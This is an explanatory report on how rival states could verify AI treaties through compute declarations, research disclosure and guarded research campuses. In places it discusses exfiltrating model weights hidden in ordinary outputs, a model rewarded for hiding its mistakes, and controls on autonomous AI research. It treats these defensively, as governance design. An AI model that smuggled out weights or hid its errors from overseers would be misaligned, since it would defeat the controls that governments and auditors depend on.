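# Transparency of frontier AI research as a means of international verification and enforcement

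## What research transparency between states means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the research that produces them. Research transparency between states means that a country lets others see which chips its laboratories own, what they run on them, which methods they have found and what their safety tests showed. This matters because governments such as those of the United States and China may come to want a limit on how far or how fast AI development goes, and neither will hold back for long if it suspects the other has not.

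Two rivals that agree on such a limit face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Each prefers mutual compliance to mutual cheating, but each gains most by cheating alone and loses most by complying alone. Suppose that in each round both states score 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat, while a state that cheats alone scores 5 and the other scores 0. In a single round, cheating scores higher whatever the other state does (5 against 3 if it complies, 1 against 0 if it cheats), so both cheat and both score 1. Any other scores in the same order would also lead both to cheat.

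The outcome can change over many rounds. Suppose that another round follows each one with probability δ, and that a state which discovers cheating stops complying for good. If discovery takes k rounds, the cheating state scores 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round, whereas complying would have scored 3 in every round. Complying therefore gives the higher expected total only if δᵏ is greater than 1/2. At δ = 0.9, this holds if discovery takes six rounds or fewer, but not if it takes seven or more. If the victim never discovers the cheating, or discovers it and keeps complying, cheating always gives the higher total.

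*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), also concludes from this game that states need ways to detect and punish cheating, and that fast detection can make up for a good deal of impatience. In one respect, the game makes cooperation easier than it is in reality, because it assumes there is always a later round worth caring about. A government that expected one hidden project to give it a lasting lead would care much less about later punishment, and its rival would want much stronger proof before signing an agreement.

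### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Developers make a model from data (the text and other media it learns from), algorithms (the code that turns data into a working model) and compute. Compute means both the specialised chips and the amount of calculation done on them, which developers count in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

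Developing a frontier AI model starts with experiments. Researchers try an idea on a small model and keep it if it yields more capability from the same compute. An unpublished method of this kind is called an algorithmic secret. Next comes a training run, in which thousands of chips run for months to set the model's weights. Shorter runs, called fine-tuning, then adjust how the model behaves. Testers look for dangerous abilities and faults. If the results satisfy the company, it puts the model to use. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference.

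The stages overlap more than this order suggests. Many recent models compute at length before they answer, and Harack and colleagues note that this may make inference much more important relative to training than it used to be. A rule that covered only training runs would then miss more of what matters.

Some parts of this process are much easier for an outsider to notice than others, and some are also easier to carry away.

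| Part of the process | Trace that an outsider could find | Can someone copy or memorise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, shipments, large buildings, power supply, cooling | No; an owner can only move or hide them |
| Data | Almost none | Yes; proving that no copy remains is extremely difficult |
| Algorithms | Almost none | Yes; a researcher can often carry the idea in memory |
| Experiments | Some chip use, hard to tell from other work | The findings, yes |
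| Training run | Months of heavy chip use and power draw | The weights copy like any file, but nobody could memorise them |
| Safety tests | Little | The questions and results, yes |
| Inference | Chip use, and public products where there are any | The outputs, yes |

Where traces exist, they show size much better than purpose. Satellite images show the rough scale of a data centre, but the same chips can train a new model or serve an old one. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

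### Transparency, monitoring, verification and enforcement

Discussions of AI treaties often fail to distinguish transparency, monitoring, verification and enforcement. Under an agreement that forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, transparency means that information about the runs is available, for instance because one state hands over a list of its chips and the work they did. Monitoring means that someone collects the information, both from the list and from other sources such as satellite images, electricity records and intelligence. Verification means showing that the information is true and complete, meaning that the listed runs used the amount of computation the state claims and no run is missing. Enforcement means that a violation has consequences, whether the injured state drops its own restraint, cuts off trade in chips or does something harsher.

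Usage of the term "verification" varies. Harack and colleagues count monitoring and reporting as parts of it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, mainly distinguish verification, which detects a violation, from enforcement, which penalises or stops it. Nuclear non-proliferation separates the two in the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects and refers apparent violations to states, mainly through the UN Security Council.

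Most of the confusion comes from equating transparency with verification. A country whose laboratories publish a thousand papers has been very open, but it has not proved that it has no secret project. Verification is also possible with very little openness, at least in principle. Baker and colleagues describe tests that would run on a secret model inside secured equipment and release only a verdict such as "pass" or "fail".

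A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Completeness is harder to prove, because to show that it has no hidden team or data centre, a state has to account for everything it does have, and some doubt will remain even then. Inspectors therefore check declarations, which are formal statements by a state or company, for errors and gaps. An ownership declaration lists the chips that the state or company owns, and a use declaration covers what those chips calculated.

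A declaration is much easier to check if it covers something finite and countable. Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and its rival accounts for 95% of their working time. The unexplained remainder is then at most the work of 5,000 chips. That could still include large-scale AI work, which Baker and colleagues define as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. The calculation also leaves out any chips the state never declared.

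### Who shows what to whom

Writers on AI treaties borrow two terms from computer security. The prover is the party whose compliance is in question, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Between rivals, each state is both, and Harack and colleagues design for the case in which each state also cheats whenever it expects to go undetected. The verifier has a harder job than an engineer who tests a product. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) contrasts developers who examine a system under their own control with outsiders who must rely on another party's signals to judge the system it operates.

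Companies do most frontier research, so a government that makes promises about AI is largely making promises about firms on its territory. The firm has to satisfy its own government, which in turn has to satisfy the rival state. Much therefore depends on who receives a given disclosure.

Public disclosure reaches everyone, including the rival state, and cannot be undone. Many more readers can check the research for mistakes or lies, but anyone can also use the methods it describes. A proposal called total research transparency would make almost all frontier research public, except model weights, some training data and a little other sensitive information.

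Disclosure to one's own government is politically easier than disclosure to other states. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A government can learn from such reports what it could truthfully declare abroad. The reports alone don't reassure a rival, because the rival also suspects the government that receives them.

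A treaty between rivals requires them to disclose information to each other. Governments dislike this kind of disclosure most, because information that proves compliance may also weaken the state that reveals it. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. For example, an inspector who visits a military base to examine nuclear weapons may also learn about the base's weak points. The harm to the state depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond the point at issue, and how much the rival's intelligence services already know.

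An ownership declaration reveals fairly little that a competitor could use, but the use declaration that Baker and colleagues propose would include model weights and training code, which a competitor could use immediately. Their scheme would have states submit this material only through technology that can test it without exposing it.

### Why most proposals start with chips

A verifier cannot monitor everything, and most proposals begin with compute. *Verification of Frontier AI* (UN Scientific Advisory Board, 2025), a brief by independent scientists, lists four properties of compute that make it the natural place to start.

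Frontier training needs enormous amounts of compute. The Board puts the growth at roughly a doubling every six months for a decade, or about a millionfold.

A large cluster of AI chips is detectable because it needs a large building and a great deal of electricity. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculate the power draw of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A server with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. A cluster of that size is now modest. Baker and colleagues wrote that in early 2025 frontier development was already close to using hundreds of thousands of chips.

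Compute is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. The Board points out that this ties verification to enforcement, since a party that can withhold chips can do so as a penalty. It also makes chips a source of dispute, and some countries already restrict their export. Finally, compute is quantifiable. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each and the time they run gives an upper limit on the FLOP they can have performed, and so on the size of any training run that used them.

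The Board adds a fifth point, concentration, which describes today's market more than chips themselves. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, and few companies are able to develop frontier AI, so a verification system needs the consent of relatively few parties.

Detectability is the weakest of these properties. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility. Developers can also split one training run between several sites. Harack and colleagues assume that such splitting will soon reduce efficiency only slightly. If so, inspectors would have to examine small data centres as well as giant ones.

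Algorithms have only the first of the four properties, since no one can build a model without them. An idea needs no facility and draws no power. Once it is published or leaked, nobody can withdraw it from use. There is also no natural unit for adding up a laboratory's ideas. Testers can estimate how much compute a method saves, but only if they have the method and can run it.

Inspection is difficult because it reveals secrets. An inspector who reads the code learns them, and even a narrow automated check for one technique reveals something about how the prover works. Harack and colleagues expect each side to propose tests that the other might accept, and they say it is unclear where this process would end. Publishing the code openly avoids the problem but gives everyone access to it.

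A verifier who counted only chips would miss improvements in algorithms. If a laboratory finds a method that halves the compute needed for a given capability, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP then permits what used to take 2 × 10²⁶, even though the number of chips has not changed. This is the main argument for transparency about research as well as hardware.

### The questions a designer must answer

The designers of such a regime have to decide what the parties must disclose, to whom, how the recipient can check it, and what happens after a breach. What the parties must disclose depends largely on the limit they have agreed to. A cap on the size of training runs requires information about chips and their use, while a ban on a particular method requires some access to the code. The choice of recipient affects how disclosures are checked, because inspectors don't need elaborate equipment to keep a method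 secret if anyone may read it.

The last question also affects the earlier ones, because a penalty that comes too late does not deter. Nuclear negotiators use the term "breakout time" for roughly how long a state would need to produce a weapon, and it affects how often inspectors have to check. An AI treaty would need a comparable estimate of how long a state would take to turn hidden chips and unpublished methods into a dangerous lead. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether yearly inspections are frequent enough.

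## Deciding what must be disclosed for a given limit

States can cheat on a treaty that requires too little disclosure, but requiring too much exposes secrets for no benefit and may lead governments to refuse to sign. The table covers five limits that rival states might agree on.

| Limit | What a verifier must know | What it need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Where the chips are; which of their work was training; the total FLOP behind each model, including later fine-tuning | Code, data, weights, test results |
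| Ban on a class of algorithms | Whether the code that ran contains the banned method; what researchers with the relevant skills are working on | Total FLOP, weights, test results, unrelated code |
| Required safety test before deployment | Which models are in use, including inside the company; how testers ran the test and what they found; whether the tested model is the one in use | Number of chips, training method |
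| Limit on automated AI research | How much research AI systems do without human direction; how much of it people review; how fast capabilities are rising | Most of the findings, weights, what customers do with the models |
| Full halt | Whether any chips anywhere are training models; whether research on stronger models has stopped | Code, data and weights of existing models, as long as those models are safe to run |

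Negotiators would still have to settle what the terms in the table mean. For a compute cap, the hard term to define is "training". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as any process that adjusts a model's weights, including fine-tuning. The draft counts operations either as 16-bit equivalents or as a plain total, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot lower the figure by changing the number format. Its definition seems to exclude the computation an existing model uses to generate training data for a new one, although this can improve the new model.

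When a rule requires a safety test before deployment, the hard term to define is "deployment". *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 proposal for US federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), counts a company's internal use of a model as deployment. It argues that a model can become dangerously capable inside the company before any customer sees it. A test required only before public release would come too late for such a model.

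A limit on automated AI research needs a measure of how much AI systems are speeding up the work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares the thresholds of three leading companies. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain from compute and algorithms together, a year at twice the normal rate would bring an 81-fold gain. Another threshold in the paper is met when a model speeds up progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. A verifier who waited for that evidence would learn of the breach only after those three months had brought about 15 months' worth of ordinary progress.

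Public test scores could give some warning that AI progress has sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 38 standard tests into one scale and tried to detect sudden accelerations in simulated data. Under moderate noise, its method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. Scores like these could justify questioning the other side but not accusing it, and a secret model would have no public scores.

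A full halt seems the simplest limit, since any training violates it, but it also covers the most activity. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, that states could, as a last resort, switch off their AI chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing models too. If the chips stay on, the verifier has to tell inference from training. If an existing model is dangerous or can do AI research, the verifier also has to know what people use it for. Monitoring use is much harder, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a handful.

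### Why a fixed cap on compute weakens

Because better methods get more capability from the same compute, a fixed compute cap permits stronger models every year. Researchers measure this with effective compute, the FLOP a run would have needed to reach the same result with the methods of an earlier date. If methods improve by a factor r each year, a run of C FLOP t years into a treaty has an effective compute of C × rᵗ.

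The most common figure for r, about 3, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024). At that rate, after three years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow models that would have needed 3³ = 27 times as much compute at the start, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is about 6, which gives 6³ = 216 times as much, or 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To keep the permitted capability constant over those three years, the parties would have to lower the cap to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP if r is 3, or 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP if r is 6.

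Lowering the cap solves only part of the problem because, as Barnett points out, better methods also let developers train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. By its estimate, such a cluster would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, and so about two years to perform 10²⁴. After three years of progress at 3× a year, the same cluster could match that two-year run in about four weeks. At 6× a year, it would need three or four days. If the trend continued until a single consumer chip was enough, Barnett thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

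### How fast algorithms improve

Nobody knows the rate of improvement well. The table gives four estimates and what each would imply for a fixed cap if the rate stayed constant for three years.

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range | Gain over three years at the central rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training only, models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95% interval) | 20× |
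| Most capable models, 2025 estimate | 6× | 1–50× | 216× |
| Models with the best methods, 2025 estimate | 9× | 3–40× | 729× |
| Matching a capability that already exists, forecast for 2026 | 20× | 2–200× (80% interval) | 8,000× |

The oldest estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, who used more than 200 evaluations of language models on standard collections of text. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's errors from its size and the amount of its training data, with a given size or amount of data counting for more in later years. The compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7× efficiency gain per year, which most writers round up to 3×. Over three years, the rounding alone changes the result from 20-fold to 27-fold. The estimate also leaves out everything developers do after the initial training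 run, such as fine-tuning a model to reason at length, although much recent progress has come from that work.

The 2025 estimate covers newer models but is based on less evidence. Ho and colleagues assume that a model's capability equals k log F + b, where F is its training compute and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Their values of 0.297 for Δb and 0.168 for k give a factor of about 6. To estimate k, they needed groups of models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, and they had only three, all from Meta's Llama series. Two of the groups imply gains of 4× and 5× a year, and the third implies 20×. Ho and colleagues distrust the third but had no strong reason to drop it. Because k is the divisor in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the result greatly. Over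 three years, their full range runs from no gain to a gain of 125,000×.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level fell by 16× to 60× a year from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the levels are averaged, and forecasts about 20× for the following year. The measure includes fine-tuning and similar work. It shows how fast others can catch up with a capability that some model already has, which is the rate that matters for a treaty meant to keep a known dangerous capability from spreading.

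The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6× a year, but this probably reflects the same evidence as the estimate by Ho and colleagues, because the figure comes from a 2024 study and the range matches their interval almost exactly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more independent estimate, based on the cost of running openly available models. After adjusting for better hardware, it finds that the price of achieving a fixed score on a test of scientific knowledge fell by 3.2× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×.

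Algorithmic progress may also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to a single design change, from older networks to the transformer. If a treaty lowers its cap on a fixed schedule, the schedule could therefore look sound for years and then fail within months. The gains also depend on the size of the training run. A constant trend implies an improvement of about 22,000 times in ten years, but the gain could be only 20 times for very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is mildly reassuring about very small hidden projects.

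Good evidence also supports compute caps. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and attributes 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute. The compute behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold in that period, while methods shared across the field improved only 7.5-fold. A cap would therefore have removed the main source of progress at the frontier, at least in those years.

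The same study found that, among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much from their compute as others. At 3× a year, that equals almost four years of progress. The figure also includes gains from better data, help from larger models and good engineering, so secret algorithms don't account for all of it. Still, a verifier who relied only on published methods to judge what a cap permits could be wrong by several years. To set the cap properly, the parties would need to know how efficient the best unpublished methods are, even though a simple compute cap was supposed to make that unnecessary.

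### Thresholds and research limits in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft deals with this problem by limiting research as well as compute. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. It sorts training runs by size:

- No one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or use more than 10²³ FLOP to modify a model that already exists.
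- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval in advance.
- Runs below 10²² FLOP need neither a report nor approval.

The upper limit is strict by current standards. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶. They chose a low figure partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, then after a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that took 10²⁴ at the start. At 6× a year, this would take about two and a half years. Developers could then legally train models as capable as the banned ones without reporting them, unless the parties had lowered the thresholds. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower them immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after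 thirty days without the consent of both the United States and China.

Before a run that needs approval, a state would have to submit all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, at the site, after checking that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. They could not take data or storage devices away, but the technical body could ask for copies of the model during and after training. A cap on compute alone would require far less disclosure. The inspectors need the code because an unfamiliar technique in it would be a sign of forbidden research. The approved list may make the disclosure somewhat easier to accept, since a run that uses only known methods would reveal fewer secrets.

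The draft restricts four kinds of research: training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training outside monitored sites, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The technical body would classify each activity as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue if the state monitored it and made it available for review. A state could not carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Auditors placed inside high-risk organisations and interviews with researchers would help to check compliance.

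Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. But they argue that a cap alone would fail because of steady algorithmic progress, sudden advances such as the transformer, and entirely different approaches to AI that may need little compute. They credit the transformer with a 7.2-fold saving, or about two years of progress at once. Barnett also thinks that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

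The plan's weakest point is that research leaves little trace. The MIRI draft expects intelligence agencies to notice large efforts, but concedes that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach undetected. The boundary of restricted research is also hard to draw, since a technique that makes a medical model cheaper to train may do the same for a general one. The draft's ban on publication also conflicts with any plan to make frontier research public, because a laboratory that published a major improvement in training would break the treaty.

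One alternative is to allow research and lower the compute cap every year. This requires a good estimate of the rate of progress, which nobody has. If the parties lowered the cap by a factor of 3 each year and methods improved by a factor of 6, the effective compute permitted would double annually and reach eight times its original level after three years. Another alternative is to limit capability directly. ARI wants the US regulator to review its compute threshold regularly and eventually to define frontier models by what they can do. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they object that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A capability limit can therefore govern whether a company may use a model, but is much less useful for deciding whether it may train one.

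### What laws and companies disclose now

Of the five limits in the first table, only a required safety test has much support in current disclosure rules. Most of these rules cover how companies assess risk. Hardly any cover chips, methods or the automation of research, and none was written for a rival government to rely on.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The Attorney General can seek penalties for violations, and the law protects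 employees who report dangers. No independent auditor has to confirm what the companies write, and they may remove trade secrets from what they publish. The model reports don't have to state how much compute went into each model, so a foreign government could not use them to check a compute cap.

New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models", an April 2026 legal summary on Mondaq. Companies will publish frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies and can question them, but it answers only to New York.

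Illinois has followed with SB 315, which also relies on published safety frameworks. ARI counts three states with framework laws and objects that these laws do not guarantee adequate frameworks. A company can publish its framework, follow it faithfully and still take too little care. Even if Illinois, California or New York checked every company thoroughly, none of them could vouch to a foreign government for a secret federal project.

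The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer must notify the European Commission. The technical documentation includes the compute used for training, which is close to what the verifier of a compute cap needs. Since August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So a foreign authority can already test some claims of American and Chinese companies. But the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts systems built exclusively for military or national security purposes. A government that wanted a covert project would keep its model out of Europe. The Commission must also protect the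 trade secrets it receives, so neither Washington nor Beijing could count on it to share what it learned about the other's laboratories.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord relies on the companies' own controls. "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", published by the Associated Press that month, reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Information would go mainly to the auditor and the board. The auditor would provide a check that the California law lacks, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a rival state could not rely on the audit.

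ARI's proposal is not law, but it comes closest to providing the information that a limit on automated AI research would require. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a major change in how much of its research AI systems do. These reports are modeled on those that publicly traded US companies already file with financial regulators.

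The reports would concentrate on figures that an examiner can check against company records, such as the share of compute used by AI systems working autonomously on research and the share of those systems' output that a person examines. Companies would also have to show that their supervisors have enough time and information to judge the work and can intervene before others build on it. Estimates such as the number of researcher hours that AI has replaced would only supplement these figures, because companies produce those estimates themselves. The federal regulator could examine a company's records or send an accredited private examiner. There would be penalties for knowingly false statements, but not for truthfully reporting bad news.

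A foreign government would see only a small part of this. The US government would publish an annual report combining the companies' figures, and the public would also get summaries of their work on safety, testing and oversight. The US government would keep each company's figures on compute and automation confidential. China could not tell from the combined report whether one laboratory had automated most of its research, and it could not check the report's accuracy. It would need the individual filings, or the findings of an examiner it trusted, before it could base its own restraint on what the companies disclosed.

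## Choosing who may see the research

A treaty between the United States and China also has to specify who may read about new methods, who may observe data centres in operation, who learns of experiments while they are still running, and how soon they get this information.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, offers four designs in *AI 2040* (2026). The main scenario, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China regulate frontier AI together and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each must be able to see how the other uses its compute. Model weights must also be safe from theft, even by a state, because stolen weights would make misuse easier and speed up covert projects (AI development hidden from the other party). The public must keep its access to frontier models, since people learn much more about a model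 by using it than by reading its test results.

### Four designs

All four designs keep the weights of frontier models in guarded data centres. They differ mainly in how much else gets out.

| Design | Who works inside the secured site | What leaves it | Who checks | New training runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Company staff and auditors; other researchers can work remotely | Almost any research information, with a public copy; weights, but only to the data centres that serve customers | US and Chinese auditors, and anyone who reads the public record | Yes |
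| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors; the researchers come and go | Reports that both sides approve; the researchers; weights, as above | US and Chinese auditors | Yes |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors, who may not leave | Weights, as above | The auditors inside | Yes |
| Ban on compute-intensive research | Nobody does large-scale research | No new research | Inspectors who check chip declarations and visit sites | No |

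Under total research transparency, a laboratory has little left to protect besides its model weights, because the public can see its code, documentation, experiments and new methods almost at once. The two governments still need auditors to check that the data centres' records are complete, because the public can study only what those records contain.

Under filtered transparency, the researchers work inside the same closed facility as the chips. Information may enter freely, but little may leave. The auditors report on matters such as what the current models can do and which design features affect safety, and the public may get a redacted version. The two governments can change how much they redact, so the arrangement can range from something close to total research transparency, with very little redacted, to something resembling algorithmic security, with almost everything redacted.

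Most leaks would come from the researchers. Guards would search people for storage devices on their way in and out, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario. Searches may stop people from carrying out model weights, but researchers could still leak training methods they remember.

Redaction also makes it harder for outsiders to help the auditors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this difficulty when it assessed the risk of companies losing control of their AI systems, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta taking part. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* (2026), a post by someone who ran the assessment, reports that METR had to tie every question to that risk in advance. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but could not ask a company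 to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a few METR employees could see and discuss all the evidence. During the first exercise with a tester inside a company, one employee spent three weeks hiding its progress from his own manager. Once METR could talk to more people, they raised points it had not considered.

The auditors in Plan A would have much better access than METR did, but any outside experts they might want to consult would still see only the redacted reports. Planned Obsolescence nevertheless predicts that a limited system of outside audits is more likely than total research transparency, which would expose powerful companies' most valuable secrets and erase much of the United States' lead.

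Algorithmic security is meant to stop methods from leaking at all. Researchers and auditors stay on site and may not send messages out. Even the auditors' reports have to stay inside, because someone could hide pieces of a model's weights in them. Each government therefore learns too little to judge the research and has to trust the auditors it sent. If the treaty let each auditor send a simple alarm signal, Beijing could learn that its auditor objected to something in an American laboratory, but it would have to respond without knowing what had happened.

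The isolation could last for years, because a method is worth stealing until others discover it. Some secrets would leak anyway, because a data centre needs code describing a model's structure, as well as the weights, to run it. The project's very rough guess is that 14% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 47% under filtered transparency and 67% under total research transparency.

A ban on compute-intensive research avoids the problem because it stops the large-scale research that would produce new secrets. Inspectors count chips and visit sites, and neither country needs digital access to the other's clusters. The MIRI draft is similar, but it permits medium-sized training runs and has inspectors read the code for them. Plan A includes a halt of about six months in 2029, but the project treats a lasting ban as a separate strategy, Plan S. Such a ban doesn't cover research that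 needs few chips.

When the AI Futures Project released the scenario, one reader proposed another arrangement, in which Chinese officials and researchers would work permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Only people with a security clearance could learn advanced methods, and passing them on would be a serious crime. The proposal is meant to slow research everywhere, since the reader believes most past advances spread because researchers gave their findings away.

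Another reader pointed out that each government would then learn of every important discovery in the other's laboratories. If someone found a method efficient enough for a small hidden cluster, either government could secretly use it. The proposer agreed that this would be very dangerous, but still preferred it to giving everyone the method. Filtered transparency has the same weakness, because the project expects that people who regularly enter and leave the site will tell their governments about most of the algorithms.

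### How total research transparency would work

The project recommends total research transparency, mainly on the grounds that bad regulation is a bigger worry than covert projects. The design depends on keeping research and inference in separate data centres.

Inference data centres run finished models for customers. They handle chatbots, robots and most of the work of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). They may run only models on an approved list. Customers can send in any request, but the data centre may send out only output that monitors have confirmed came from the model. Otherwise, someone could send out a model's weights disguised as an answer.

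Companies train models and run experiments in research data centres. These are much more dangerous, because AI systems there could help to build better AI systems, which could then speed up the research further. The companies would still own and operate them. Each site would be a campus containing several companies' data centres, where American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices would make sure that every company recorded its activities. The information goes into three databases:

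- The opaque internal database holds the weights, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it runs, some of the training data and some of the settings for training runs. Nobody can look at its contents directly, not even the company's own researchers.
- The transparent internal database holds everything else, including code, the instructions people give to AI systems and the reasoning those systems write out. Only researchers on the campus can read it directly.
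- The public database is a record of everything that enters or leaves the campus, including the commands of researchers who work remotely and requests from the public. Anyone can read it.

Anyone can request information from the transparent internal database, but the outgoing link carries only about 1 megabyte a second, so a continuous auction sets the order of requests. Whatever leaves the campus also goes into the public database, where anyone can read it for free.

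Suppose a university team suspects that a company rewarded a new model for hiding its mistakes. The team could have an AI system search the code and training records on the campus and write a 5,000-word report of about 30 kilobytes. Once the team won the bandwidth, the report would take 0.03 seconds to send. The company's competitors and regulators could read it as soon as the team could. Anyone who doubted the report could request the underlying files.

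The link could carry almost 2.9 million reports of that length a day, so the limit hardly restricts text. The limit matters more for large datasets. Ten terabytes of training data would take almost four months to send, even if nothing else used the link.

The auction may not work well, because everyone gets a free copy and each interested party can wait for someone else to pay. A rich company could also bid heavily to delay an embarrassing report. Reserving just 1% of the link for free requests would be a remedy, since that share could still carry about 29,000 reports a day.

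Outsiders can also run their own experiments, because anyone may buy compute on the campus and have the same access as researchers at a frontier company. They could test a partly trained model, watch its errors fall as training continues, or ask an AI system to carry out an analysis. They send in code and get back results, while the weights stay on the campus. The main difference between outsiders and company researchers would be money, since a university could probably afford to study a frontier model but not to train one.

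Plan A also divides the use of finished models into three levels of risk. The extreme-risk level covers AI systems that do AI research. These systems need direct access to research chips, so they run on the research campus, in a cluster that monitors have confirmed is used only for inference. The companies must also keep them under strict controls.

The high-risk level covers using AI to build robots, AI chips or chip-making equipment, or to do dangerous research, such as work that could help someone engineer a pandemic. These uses take place in inference data centres, which must log what the AI systems do.

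Everything else, including casual conversation and most medical, legal and commercial work, is lower risk and may run with zero data retention, meaning the operator keeps no record of what the customer asked or what the model answered. The models would still refuse some requests, and filters would screen for misuse. Only models behind the frontier qualify for true zero retention.

Guards would carry the high-risk logs, and some of the lower-risk logs that operators had kept, to the research campuses for safety researchers to study. These logs would need special protection, because anyone could request a stranger's conversations if the logs went into the transparent internal database. In Planned Obsolescence, customer data is hidden from researchers as well as the public, so researchers might have to study the logs through an AI system or with personal details removed.

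### What the bandwidth cap protects

The limit on outgoing data is mainly meant to protect the weights. Someone could hide pieces of a model in ordinary-looking results and put them back together outside. At 1 megabyte a second, the link carries 86.4 gigabytes a day. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, so a thief who controlled the whole link would need about 12 days to copy it.

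| Size of the model | With the whole link | With 10% of the link | With 1% of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 gigabytes | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 10 gigabytes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

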